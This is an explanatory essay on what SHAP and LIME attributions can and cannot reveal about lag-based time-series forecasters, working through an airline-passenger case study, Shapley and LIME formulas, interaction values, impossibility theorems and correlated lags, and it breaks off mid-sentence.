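# Why SHAP and LIME can show which past inputs drove a time-series forecast but not why they mattered

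## Forecasting from past values, and four questions about a forecast

SHAP and LIME explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a score for how far it moved that output. Analysts have used them widely on tables of data and on images, and now also use them on forecasting models, where most of the inputs are past values of the series that the model predicts. In a forecast of monthly data, the value from twelve months earlier often gets the highest score. That score measures how much the model relied on the value, based on one particular way of removing it. It does not explain why the model relied on the value, and it is not a finding about the yearly cycle behind the data.

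### The vocabulary of forecasting

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one variable over time, usually at regular intervals. Penn State's introductory course *Time Series Basics* notes that the order of the values matters because later values depend on earlier ones. A common example is the number of international airline passengers, in thousands, for each month from January 1949 to December 1960. R Documentation's *Monthly Airline Passenger Numbers 1949-1960* traces the data to Series G in a textbook by Box, Jenkins and Reinsel.

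The highest count in that series is 622, for July 1960. Suppose an analyst wants to forecast it at the end of June. A lag is a past value of the series used as an input, numbered by how many steps back it is from the month being forecast. The June figure, 535, is lag 1, the May figure, 472, is lag 2, and the figure for July 1959, 548, is lag 12. The stretch of past values that a model reads for one forecast is its input window. A model with twelve lags has a window from July 1959 to June 1960.

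The forecast horizon is the number of steps ahead being forecast. At a horizon of one month, every lag is available. An analyst who forecasts July 1960 at the end of January has a horizon of six months and does not yet have lags 1 to 5. She can train a separate model for the longer horizon or feed a one-month model its own forecasts as if they were data. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) reports that the winner of M5, a large competition in forecasting retail sales, averaged models of both kinds.

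Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is calculated separately for each lag. Penn State calculates it for the yearly number of earthquakes above magnitude 7 over 99 years. The autocorrelation is 0.54 at a lag of one year, 0.42 at two years and 0.06 at eight years, so a year with many large earthquakes tends to follow another such year, and the correlation weakens at longer lags.

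Seasonality is a pattern that repeats with a fixed period, such as a day, a week or a year. The airline counts peak in July or August in each of the twelve years, as the full listing in *A pre-loaded example dataset in R* (2026) shows. They also grow, from an average of 127 thousand passengers a month in 1949 to 476 thousand in 1960. Lag 12 is a good guide to the next value because it comes from the same season and is only one year's growth behind.

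### A model one can read, and models one cannot

For the earthquakes, Penn State fits about the simplest forecaster there is. It multiplies last year's count by 0.543 and adds 9.19. The fourth year of the record had 10 large earthquakes, so the forecast for the fifth is 14.6, and the true count was 16. Statisticians call this an autoregressive model, because it is a regression of the series on itself. With two lags the forecast becomes

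$$\hat{x}_t = \alpha + \phi_1 x_{t-1} + \phi_2 x_{t-2},$$

where $x_{t-1}$ and $x_{t-2}$ are the two latest values, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are fixed weights, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the general level.

The statistician Udny Yule proposed a model of this form in 1927 for the number of sunspots, which rises and falls over about eleven years. The textbook chapter *Autoregressive Models* derives his weights from the equation of a swinging pendulum as $\phi_1 = 2\cos\omega$ and $\phi_2 = -1$, where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the length of the cycle. For a cycle of exactly eleven years, $\phi_1$ is about 1.68. If values are measured from the average, the first two years are 0 and 10, and the random disturbance that Yule added each year is left out, the model produces 16.8, 18.3, 14.0, 5.2, −5.2 and so on, and returns to 0 eleven years after the first year.

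This model is fully transparent. It multiplies the latest value by 1.68 and subtracts the value before it. Its output has an eleven-year cycle, even though it doesn't use the value from eleven years ago. A list of its inputs would therefore show only lags 1 and 2, with no sign of the cycle.

Many of the most accurate forecasters have no such equation to read. The leading entries in M5 used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts an input window through yes-or-no tests, such as whether lag 12 is above 400, and returns a number at the end of each path. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and sums their outputs. A model with 600 trees, each at most three tests deep, can hold 4,200 tests and 4,800 output values. Neural networks can be much larger. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports that TimesFM-3, which Google released in August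 2026, has 330 million parameters. TimesFM-3 is a time-series foundation model, a large model pretrained on many series that forecasts new ones without further training.

People call such models black boxes, although the owner of a boosted-tree model can print every test in it. She can't tell from reading 4,200 tests what would happen to the forecast if last July had been busier. In a linear model, one coefficient answers that question for all cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes this direct view as something economists give up in exchange for more flexible forecasters.

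An attribution is a number assigned to one input for its share in a single forecast or in the model's forecasts generally. It always compares the forecast with a baseline, which is a reference input or set of reference data. For example, the average year has 20.2 large earthquakes, and the earthquake model forecasts the same number after an average year. After a year with 10, it forecasts 14.6. Lag 1 is the model's only input, so the whole difference, about five and a half fewer earthquakes, belongs to it. The difference is much harder to divide among the inputs of a model with sixteen inputs and 600 trees. SHAP and LIME both approach this problem by changing inputs and recording the model's output.

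### A case study with airline passengers

Shukla (2025), in *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP*, applied both methods to the airline series, arranged as a table with one row per month. Each row held the previous twelve values, their mean and standard deviation, and two numbers that encode the calendar month as a point on a circle, so that December sits next to January. Shukla trained 600 boosted trees of depth 3 on the months through December 1958 and tested them on the 24 months of 1959 and 1960. Months in the first year lack twelve earlier values, which leaves 108 rows for training.

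Averaged over the test months, SHAP values ranked lag 12 first by a wide margin, followed by lag 1, then lag 11 and the month encodings. LIME, which explains one forecast at a time, gave a similar result for July 1959. Lag 12 and the twelve-month mean raised that forecast most, and lag 6 lowered it slightly. As a check, Shukla shuffled each input in turn, measured how much the error grew, and found much the same ranking. He concluded that yearly seasonality and short-term persistence drive the predictions, and he described the weight on lag 12 as "aligning with the known yearly seasonality of airline passenger traffic".

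The paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text correctly gives the range of the series as roughly 104 to 622 thousand, but the table of descriptive statistics gives a minimum of 79, a maximum of 243 and a mean of 159.4. The real mean is 280. The table of correlations gives 0.98 at lag 12 but only 0.09 at lag 11, which is hard to believe for a series that grew almost fourfold. Some of the reported errors are impossible for the real data. For exponential smoothing, one of the comparison models, Shukla reports an average error of 5.10% and a root mean squared error of 11.90. Every month of 1959 and 1960 had at least 342 thousand passengers, so an average error of 5.10% means an average miss of more than 17 thousand, and a root mean squared error is never smaller than the average miss. Some of the figures may come from another series. The study is therefore weak evidence about airline traffic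 or boosted trees, but it is still a good example of how people read attributions, because Shukla explicitly makes the common inference from "lag 12 has the highest score" to "yearly seasonality drives the forecast".

Much of that conclusion was in place before he computed any score. A plot of the series shows the summer peaks. The standard model for these data, which R Documentation calls the classic "airline model", assumes a twelve-month period, and the textbook edition cited there dates from 1976. Shukla had also put the number twelve into his own model three times, as the window length, the span of the rolling mean and the period of the month encodings. The twelve-month window kept lag 13 out of his SHAP ranking, although *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026) found that lag 13 stood out alongside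 lags 1 and 12 in a transformed version of the same series.

Suppose someone has the trained model and the SHAP scores, but the columns are only numbered, and nothing mentions dates or airlines. She can learn that the output changes a lot when column 12 changes, but not that the columns are months, that twelve of them make a year, or that people fly more in summer. The analyst's conclusion about seasonality relied on already knowing those facts.

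Shukla cites the agreement between SHAP and his correlation table as support, but that agreement is also weaker than he suggests. Lag 11 has the lowest correlation of the twelve lags in the table and the third-highest SHAP score. If both figures are right, lag 11 gave the model information that a simple correlation misses, perhaps in combination with another input. The discrepancy would have been worth investigating, since neither the scores nor prior knowledge of the yearly cycle explains it.

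### Four questions

The case study conflates four questions that a person might mean when asking why a model made a forecast. Each question has a different answer for lag 12.

1. *Reliance: which inputs did the forecast depend on?* The forecasts depended on lag 12 more than on any other input, when the comparison was with inputs set to their training averages.
2. *Use: how did the model turn them into the forecast?* Higher values of lag 12 generally went with higher forecasts, but the rule that the 600 trees jointly apply to it is unknown.
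3. *Training: why did training produce that dependence?* Most likely because tests on lag 12 removed a lot of error in the 108 training rows, where each month looked like the same month a year before plus some growth.
4. *Process: why are past and future related in the world?* Presumably because holidays and weather bring travellers to airports at the same time every year, and the table held no information about either.

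Only the answer about reliance comes directly from the SHAP scores. The answer about use depends on a plot of those scores against the values of lag 12, and the other two require knowledge of how tree models learn and how people travel.

The gap between reliance and use is the easiest to underrate. Suppose two small forecasters read only lag 12. One multiplies it by 1.1. The other returns 540 if lag 12 is above 450 and 254 otherwise. For July 1959, lag 12 is 491, and both forecast 540. Replacing lag 12 with its training average of 231, which is how Shukla removes an input, lowers both forecasts to 254. The attribution for lag 12 is therefore 286 for both models, which correctly describes how much each relies on it. A year later, lag 12 is 548. The multiplying model forecasts 603 and the other still forecasts 540, while the true figure is 622. The July 1959 attributions would not have helped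 someone decide that year which model to trust with a growing airline.

A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that we can examine attributions from many months instead of one. If we plot the attribution against lag 12 across those months, the multiplying model produces a straight line and the other produces a step. Shukla drew such a plot. This kind of plot reveals something about use, and nearly everything when there is only one input. But with sixteen overlapping inputs, including the last twelve values and their mean, the same plot is compatible with many rules. How much a collection of attributions can reveal about use is a matter of degree, and this is where a strict separation of the four questions is most open to challenge.

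The question about training is how the model came to depend on an input. At each step, a boosted-tree program keeps the test that most reduces the error, and with Shukla's settings each tree uses a random 90% of the rows and columns. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the random draw can determine which one the model depends on. A different draw could then produce different scores with equally good forecasts. For a foundation model, the training history is longer and harder to inspect because the model learned from other people's data, which may even include the series being forecast. *Foundation or Formula?* cites a count by Meyer and colleagues in which only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models had never appeared in any model's pretraining data. A pretrained model's forecast of the airline series could reflect a general pattern of using the value from one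 period earlier or memorization of these 144 numbers, and a high score for lag 12 would be consistent with both.

Even a fully readable model can leave open what process in the world produced the data. The earthquake equation fully answers the questions about reliance and use, but its weight of 0.543 doesn't show whether large earthquakes set off others or whether some slow change underground makes them frequent for decades at a time. *A pre-loaded example dataset in R* includes a fit of the classic airline model to the airline series in its proper order and another to the series reversed, running from December 1960 back to January 1949. Estimated by maximum likelihood, the model's two weights are −0.4018 and −0.5569 in both fits, identical to four decimal places. The model accounts for the earlier years from the later ones just as well as the other way round, though no one supposes that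 the passengers of 1960 caused those of 1959.

Textbooks on time series have long treated explanation and prediction as separate aims. *Time Series Basics*, a chapter that makes this distinction, illustrates explanation with a household's monthly energy use, which outdoor temperature and hours of daylight partly explain. Last January's energy use might predict this January's very well without explaining it, because cold weather and short days affect energy use in both months. The chapter also notes that knowing all the autocorrelations of a series does not necessarily determine the model that produced it. García-García and colleagues make a related point about attribution, noting that SHAP describes the correlations a model uses, which need not be causal.

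Knowing which inputs a model relied on can still rule out some answers to the other questions. If lag 12 had scored close to zero, it would be hard to maintain that the model forecasts by copying last year's value, although information about the season could still have reached the model through the month encodings. Experiments can test the stronger claim that attribution answers the question about reliance and leaves use, training and process to other kinds of evidence. That claim would be in doubt if attributions alone, on series where nobody supplied the answer beforehand, regularly identified the rule a model had learned or the process that generated the data. The claim also assumes that the scores measure reliance correctly, which is far from guaranteed when each past value closely resembles its neighbours.

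## What SHAP and LIME calculate when the inputs are past values

SHAP and LIME both run a model on many altered versions of one input window and turn the resulting forecasts into a score for each lag, without needing access to the model's equations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and tested it on classifiers of text and images. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Other researchers had already applied the formula to predictions. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum with one term per input, and that Shapley's formula is the only way of setting those terms that has three properties they wanted.

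### Dividing a forecast among the lags

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate Shapley's problem with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. If we know the profit for every possible group, we can calculate how much it rises when an employee joins each group, and pay her a weighted average of those rises. In a forecast, the lags correspond to the employees and the forecast value to the profit.

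A company can open with half its staff, but a model trained on twelve lags needs twelve numbers. SHAP therefore needs a rule for running the model on a coalition, which is a subset of lags whose values count as known. The usual rule keeps the lags in the coalition at their actual values, fills in the others from $K$ windows of training data, and averages the forecasts:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_S, x^{k}_{\bar S}).$$

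Here $S$ is the coalition of known lags, $x_S$ holds their actual values, and $x^{k}_{\bar S}$ holds the values of the other lags in training window $k$. This is marginal replacement, which ignores any relation between the known lags and the filled-in ones. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses conditional replacement, where the filled-in values are plausible given the known ones, but they approximated it with marginal replacement. The value $v$ is the model's average forecast over the training windows when no lags are known, and the forecast being explained when all of them are.

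The score of lag $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $M$ is their number and $|S|$ is the size of the coalition. The bracket is the change in the average forecast when lag $i$ joins coalition $S$. To see where the fraction comes from, imagine the lags becoming known one at a time. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the lags in $S$ come before lag $i$. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, write this out for three inputs. The change counts for a third when the input joins first, a third when it joins last, and a sixth for each of the two ways it can join second.

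In any one order, the changes lead step by step from the average forecast to the actual one, so they add up to the difference between the two. Averaging over orders preserves that sum:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i, \qquad \phi_0 = v(\varnothing).$$

Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy, and other writers call it completeness. Their second property, missingness, gives an absent input a score of zero. Their third, consistency, means that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's score does not fall.

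The proof that only Shapley's formula has all three properties takes $v$ as given. It settles only how to divide the credit once somebody has decided what removing a lag means, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to trust SHAP scores. A different rule for filling in the missing lags produces a different $v$ and a different set of scores, which is again the only set with all three properties for that $v$. For a July forecast, comparing with past Julys instead of with all months would change the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the definition of $v$ often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method, and conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions.

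### Estimating the scores by sampling

Each added input doubles the number of coalitions. Twelve lags form 4,096, and the sixteen inputs of Shukla's airline model form 65,536. With his 108 training rows as the reference data, the full calculation for a single forecast would take about seven million runs of the model. Software therefore usually estimates the scores or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Chen and colleagues describe methods for tree and linear models that are much faster than general-purpose sampling.

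The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to treat the lags as becoming known one at a time. In each repetition, the program picks a random training window and a random order of the inputs. It then replaces the values in that window, one by one, with those of the window being explained, and records how much the forecast changes each time. With sixteen inputs, each repetition takes seventeen runs of the model. After a few thousand repetitions, the average change for each lag is close to its Shapley value.

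Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression instead. The program calculates $v(S)$ for a sample of coalitions and looks for the numbers $\phi_0, \dots, \phi_M$ that best reproduce those results when it adds $\phi_0$ to the scores of the lags in each coalition. It gives each coalition the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exactly the Shapley values when it uses these weights and includes every coalition. With twelve lags, a coalition of one or eleven lags has 252 times the weight of a coalition of six. Aas and colleagues explain that most coalitions therefore have little effect on the result, and that a program can closely approximate the Shapley values with far fewer model runs by sampling coalitions in proportion to their weights.

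Random sampling makes the scores vary slightly from run to run, which can swap the ranks of two lags with similar scores. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) reports that Kernel SHAP fails on long windows because part of its weight formula underflows, meaning that the value becomes too small for the computer to represent.

### LIME in four steps

Suppose a forecaster uses two lags and the current window has lag 1 at 120 and lag 2 at 90. Its rule is

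$$\text{forecast} = 100 + 0.6\,(\text{lag 1} - 100) + 0.3\,(\text{lag 2} - 100),$$

so it forecasts 109. In its simplest form for numerical inputs, LIME explains this forecast as follows.

1. It perturbs the window by adding random noise to each lag, which might produce the windows (123, 88) and (141, 60) along with several thousand others.
2. It queries the model, which forecasts 110.2 for the window (123, 88).
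3. It weights each perturbed window by its closeness to the real one, usually with the formula $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the two windows and $\sigma$ is a width that the user sets. If $\sigma$ is 10, the window (123, 88) has a weight of 0.88 and the window (141, 60) has a weight below two millionths.
4. It fits a linear model to the forecasts by least squares, so that errors on close windows count most, and reports the coefficients.

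The linear model $g$ minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$, where $z$ runs over the perturbed windows and $\pi(z)$ is each window's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of inputs $g$ may use, to keep the explanation short enough to read.

The forecaster here is already linear, so LIME recovers its slopes, 0.6 and 0.3, whatever the width of the neighbourhood it samples. For a curved model, a narrow neighbourhood approximates the slope of the forecast at the current window, while a wide one describes a general tendency over a range of windows. For lagged inputs, García-García and colleagues ask whether "local" should mean neighbouring points in time or moments with similar past values. They also warn that adding independent noise to the lags can break the autocorrelation of the series and produce windows that it could never have generated. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues,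 2021) addresses this problem by replacing whole segments of the window instead of perturbing single lags.

The version that Ribeiro and colleagues described deletes words from a text or greys out patches of an image, then fits the linear model to a list of which parts are present rather than to raw values. In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The scores revealed a problem that the high accuracy had hidden, but recognizing it took a reader who knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The same kind of check could expose a forecaster that relied on a row number or a leaked future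 value.

### Two correct answers for a linear forecaster

For a linear model, SHAP needs no sampling. Write the model as $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ and let lag $i$ join any coalition. Every other term is the same before and after, so it cancels. The term for lag $i$ changes from its average, $w_i\,\mathrm{E}[x_i]$, to its actual value, $w_i x_i$. The change is the same for every coalition, and the Shapley weights sum to one, so

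$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i]).$$

Each input's score is its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. The scores are added to the forecast for an average window, which Aas and colleagues give as $\phi_0 = b + \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{E}[x_j]$. Lundberg and Lee give $\phi_0 = b$, which leaves out the means, so the total doesn't equal the forecast unless $\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{E}[x_j]$ is zero. In the example, $b$ is 10, and adding the scores to it would give 19 instead of the forecast of 109.

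Both lags average 100 in the training data, so SHAP assigns lag 1 a score of 0.6 × 20 = +12 and lag 2 a score of 0.3 × (−10) = −3. Adding these scores to the average forecast of 100 gives the model's forecast of 109.

Villani and colleagues derive the same formula for autoregressive models of any length, except that they use whatever value replaces the lag instead of the mean. The formula applies directly to Yule's sunspot model, whose weights are 1.68 and −1. If the last two values were both 10 above the average, the model forecasts a value 6.8 above it, and the scores are +16.8 for lag 1 and −10 for lag 2. These scores are exact, but they don't show the eleven-year cycle. Villani and colleagues also give formulas for models that include past random shocks, but those are doubtful because their derivation replaces each shock with the difference between two successive values of the series.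 In such models, a shock is generally the difference between a value and its forecast.

In the two-lag example, SHAP gives +12 and −3, while LIME on raw values gives 0.6 and 0.3. LIME's numbers are slopes, meaning the change in the forecast per unit of change in each lag, and the slope for lag 1 would be the same if lag 1 were 100 or 150. A SHAP score also depends on how far the lag is from its average. If lag 1 were exactly at its average of 100, its SHAP score would be zero, although the forecast would still change by 0.6 for each unit of change in lag 1.

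Lag 2 has a SHAP score of −3 because it is below average, even though its slope is positive. The negative score does not mean that higher values of lag 2 lower the forecast. SHAP is the better tool for a manager who wants to know why this month's forecast is 109 when the usual one is 100. If the statistics office then revises lag 2 from 90 to 95, LIME's slope shows that the forecast will rise by 1.5. Multiplying the slopes by the raw values gives a third decomposition, which adds 72 and 27 to the constant of 10. As Chen and colleagues point out, this amounts to comparing each input with zero, which has little meaning for a series that never falls near zero.

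By default, LIME's standard software divides each input's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. Its linear model then uses only whether each perturbed value falls in the same bin as the real one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, for a linear forecaster, the coefficient converges to the slope times the difference between the mean of that bin and the average of the other bins' means. Anyone who runs the software on a table of lags will therefore probably see neither slopes nor SHAP scores.

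Suppose the bin means for both lags are 80, 95, 105 and 120, with lag 1 in the top bin and lag 2 in the second. Default LIME reports 0.6 × 26.7 = +16 for lag 1 and 0.3 × (−6.7) = −2 for lag 2. These scores resemble SHAP's, but they don't add up to the difference between 100 and 109, and they would be the same for any other window in the same bins. LIME scores are also hard to interpret without the settings that produced them. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with five bins instead of four, an input in the middle bin of evenly spread data can score zero however steep its slope. For a nonlinear model trained on wine data, changing the width reversed the sign of one coefficient.

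### A product and a sum with the same scores

Linear models are an easy case because each lag contributes the same amount whatever the values of the others. Suppose one forecaster multiplies lag 1 by lag 2 and another adds them. The baseline sets a removed lag to 0. When both lags equal 2, both models forecast 4.

Suppose one model multiplies lag 1 by lag 2 and another adds them, with both lags equal to 2 and a baseline of 0 for each. In the product model, lag 1 adds nothing to the forecast when it joins first, because lag 2 is still 0, and adds 4 when it joins second. Its SHAP attribution is the average, 2. In the sum model, lag 1 adds 2 in either order, so its attribution is also 2. The same holds for lag 2, so both models have the attributions (2, 2). But if lag 1 actually fell to 0, the product model would forecast 0 and the sum model would forecast 2.

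The attributions are correct and the adding-up property holds for both models. Averaging over orders hides the difference between them, since 0 and 4 have the same average as 2 and 2. So a score of 2 doesn't necessarily mean that the forecast would be 2 lower without the lag. Removing the lag would lower the sum by 2 but the product by 4.

LIME with a narrow width does distinguish these two models, because near this window the product has slopes of 2 and 2 and the sum has slopes of 1 and 1. It does not distinguish the product from a third model, 2 × lag 1 + 2 × lag 2 − 4, which has the same forecast and slopes at this window. But when both lags are 0, the product forecasts 0 and the third model forecasts −4.

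### How much interaction values and plots recover

Someone who uses SHAP regularly would object that nobody has to stop at one score per lag. SHAP interaction values measure what two inputs do jointly. For inputs $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $S$ of other inputs, the joint effect is

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S),$$

and the method averages this over coalitions and splits the result equally between the two inputs. For the product above it is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. For the sum it is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The objection is right: interaction values do distinguish the product from the sum. The table adds three other rules that also forecast 4 when both lags are 2.

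| Rule | SHAP scores | Joint effect | Forecast if lag 1 falls to 0 | Forecast if both lags rise to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 plus lag 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Half the sum of the squared lags | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Lag 1 times lag 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Twice the smaller lag | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 if both lags exceed 1, otherwise 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With two lags and a single baseline, the scores and the joint effect together depend on four runs of the model, one for each combination of the lags set to 2 or 0. A reader can use them to work out the forecast when a lag falls to 0, because that was one of the runs, but not when the lags rise to 3.

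Dependence plots, such as Shukla's plot of the scores of lag 12 against its values, supply some of the missing information. For the sum, the score of lag 1 always equals lag 1, so the points form a straight line. For the product, the score is half the product of lag 1 and lag 2, so forecasts with the same lag 1 can have different scores, and colouring the points by lag 2 shows how the score depends on it. Chen and colleagues' dependence plot for a model that predicts income from census data shows both a curve and an interaction.

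But these plots work only if the lags vary separately, and neighbouring lags in a time series often don't. Suppose lag 1 and lag 2 are always equal. Lag 1's score is then half its squared value under both the product rule and the rule that halves the sum of squares. The two plots are identical, even though setting lag 1 alone to 0 would reduce the product forecast to 0 and only halve the other. Interaction values still distinguish the two rules, so they and the plot are more useful together than alone.

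With three or more inputs, even scores for pairs of lags can fail to distinguish two models. If three lags all equal 2 and the baseline is 0, a model that multiplies them forecasts 8. A model that adds the products of the three pairs and subtracts two-thirds of the sum of the lags also forecasts 8, since 12 − 4 = 8. In both models, every lag has a SHAP score of 8/3 and every pair has a joint effect of 4. But if lag 1 falls to 0, the first model forecasts 0 and the second forecasts 4/3. Scores for triples would distinguish the models, but Shukla's sixteen inputs form 120 pairs and 560 triples. An analyst who has to study hundreds of scores for each forecast loses most of the simplicity that made attributions attractive, and it is often easier to run the model on the windows she cares about.

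### The impossibility theorems

These examples are small and deliberately awkward. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, published in the journal PNAS, proved a general result of the same kind. They treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. An analyst has the attribution for one input window and wants to decide whether the model has some property around that window, for example whether a small rise in lag 1 raises the forecast. Her rule has a sensitivity, which is its chance of a correct yes on the worst model that has the property, and a specificity, its chance of a correct no on the worst model that lacks it. Under the conditions of the theorems,

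$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin, and ignoring the attribution altogether, already achieves a total of 1.

The theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the forecast and the average forecast over the reference data. It is linear if the scores for a sum of models equal the sums of the scores for each model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. LIME generally isn't complete, so the theorems don't cover it. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in opposite ways near the window and make up the difference elsewhere, where some of the reference data lie. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition.

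An example with one lag shows how the proof can work. The reference values of lag 1 are 90 and 110, equally often, and its current value is 120. Model A's forecast always equals lag 1. Model B's forecast also equals lag 1 up to 110, then climbs steeply to 125 when lag 1 is 115, and after that falls by one for each unit that lag 1 rises. Both models forecast 120 now and average 100 over the reference values, so any complete method must give lag 1 a score of +20 in both. Yet if lag 1 rises to 121, model A forecasts 121 and model B forecasts 119, so the score alone is not enough to tell the models apart.

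The result concerns the worst case over a class of models. It doesn't estimate how often trained forecasters resemble model B, and someone with good grounds to believe that a forecaster is smooth can infer more from its scores than the theorems guarantee. The theorems also don't rule out several ways of learning how a model behaves. If the model is known to be linear, dividing the score by the lag's deviation from its mean gives the slope (12 / 20 = 0.6). Gradients describe behaviour very close to the window. Repeated runs of the model can answer a well-defined question, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. In the example, one extra run at 121 is enough. Attributions for many windows also fall outside a theorem about one attribution, but they are informative partly because they too involve running the model on other inputs.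 The score at 121 would be 21 for model A and 19 for model B, which distinguishes the models just as the extra run does.

The theorems limit what a person can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies both requirements, as SHAP does. Later accounts sometimes misstate this. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

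Research since then has mostly found more limits. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares the set of all models that would make the same forecast for a given window with the subset that would also have the same explanation. It calls the explanation informative if the subset is less complex, measured by how well its models can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. The standard is strict, because an explanation can rule out many models and still fail if the remaining ones are as varied as before. The result for shallow trees does not automatically apply to Shukla's model. Each of its trees was only three tests deep, but the model added 600 of them together, and a single tree that reproduced their sum could be far deeper.

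*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of a model's correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its example is a lending model retrained 20 times with different random seeds. SHAP can rank income first in about half of the retrained models and debt-to-income ratio first in the rest, even though it calculates each model's Shapley values correctly. Neighbouring lags of a time series are often at least as correlated as those two inputs.

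## Correlated past values and the problem of removing one of them

In a table of lags, the column for lag 2 is the column for lag 1 moved down one row, so the correlation between them is almost exactly the autocorrelation of the series at one step. For the yearly earthquake counts, it is 0.54. Most series that people want to forecast drift or change gradually, which makes their past useful but also makes neighbouring lags resemble each other. A monthly series that depended only on its value a year earlier would be an exception, because its lags 1 to 12 would be uncorrelated with each other.

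This resemblance causes trouble for any method that scores a lag by removing it. The forecaster must still be given a number in every position, and the remaining lags limit which replacements are plausible. Shukla filled gaps with training averages. For the July 1959 airline forecast, that replaces the real July 1958 value of 491 thousand passengers with 231 thousand, while August 1958 stays at 505 thousand. Traffic would then have more than doubled in a month, but it never rose by more than a quarter from one month to the next in the twelve years of the series. The row would also keep a twelve-month mean calculated from the real 491 thousand.

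Such a window is off-distribution, meaning the real process would rarely or never produce it. The boosted trees still return a forecast for it, but no training row resembled it, so training did nothing to make that forecast accurate.

### Two rules for filling the gap

For a coalition $S$ of known lags, marginal replacement ignores those lags when it fills in the others:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

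Conditional replacement takes the known lags into account:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the random values of the missing lags. Many papers call the first rule interventional and the second observational. If the lags are independent, conditioning makes no difference and the rules agree. Otherwise they generally give different scores.

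Marginal replacement needs only a stock of training windows. Conditional replacement needs an estimate of how the lags vary together. The simplest method that Aas and colleagues propose treats the lags as jointly normal, so that the missing ones have the average

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S),$$

where $\mu$ holds the averages of the lags and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances. With one known lag and one missing lag of equal spread, this is the missing lag's average plus the correlation times the known lag's deviation from its own average.

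### Credit for a lag the model never reads

Take a series with an average of zero that follows

$$x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

The best forecaster multiplies lag 1 by 0.8 and ignores everything earlier. If lag 1 and lag 2 both equal 1, the forecast is 0.8. The average forecast is 0, so the SHAP scores for the two lags must add up to 0.8.

Under either rule, the forecast averages 0 when no lags are known and is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 whenever lag 1 is known. The rules differ only when lag 2 is known and lag 1 is missing. Marginal replacement draws lag 1 from the whole series, where it averages 0, so the forecast averages 0. Conditional replacement draws lag 1 from values that could have followed a lag 2 value of 1. These values average 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 by the equation above, so the forecast averages 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

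| Known lags | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lag 2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The scores average over the two orders in which the lags can join. Marginal replacement gives

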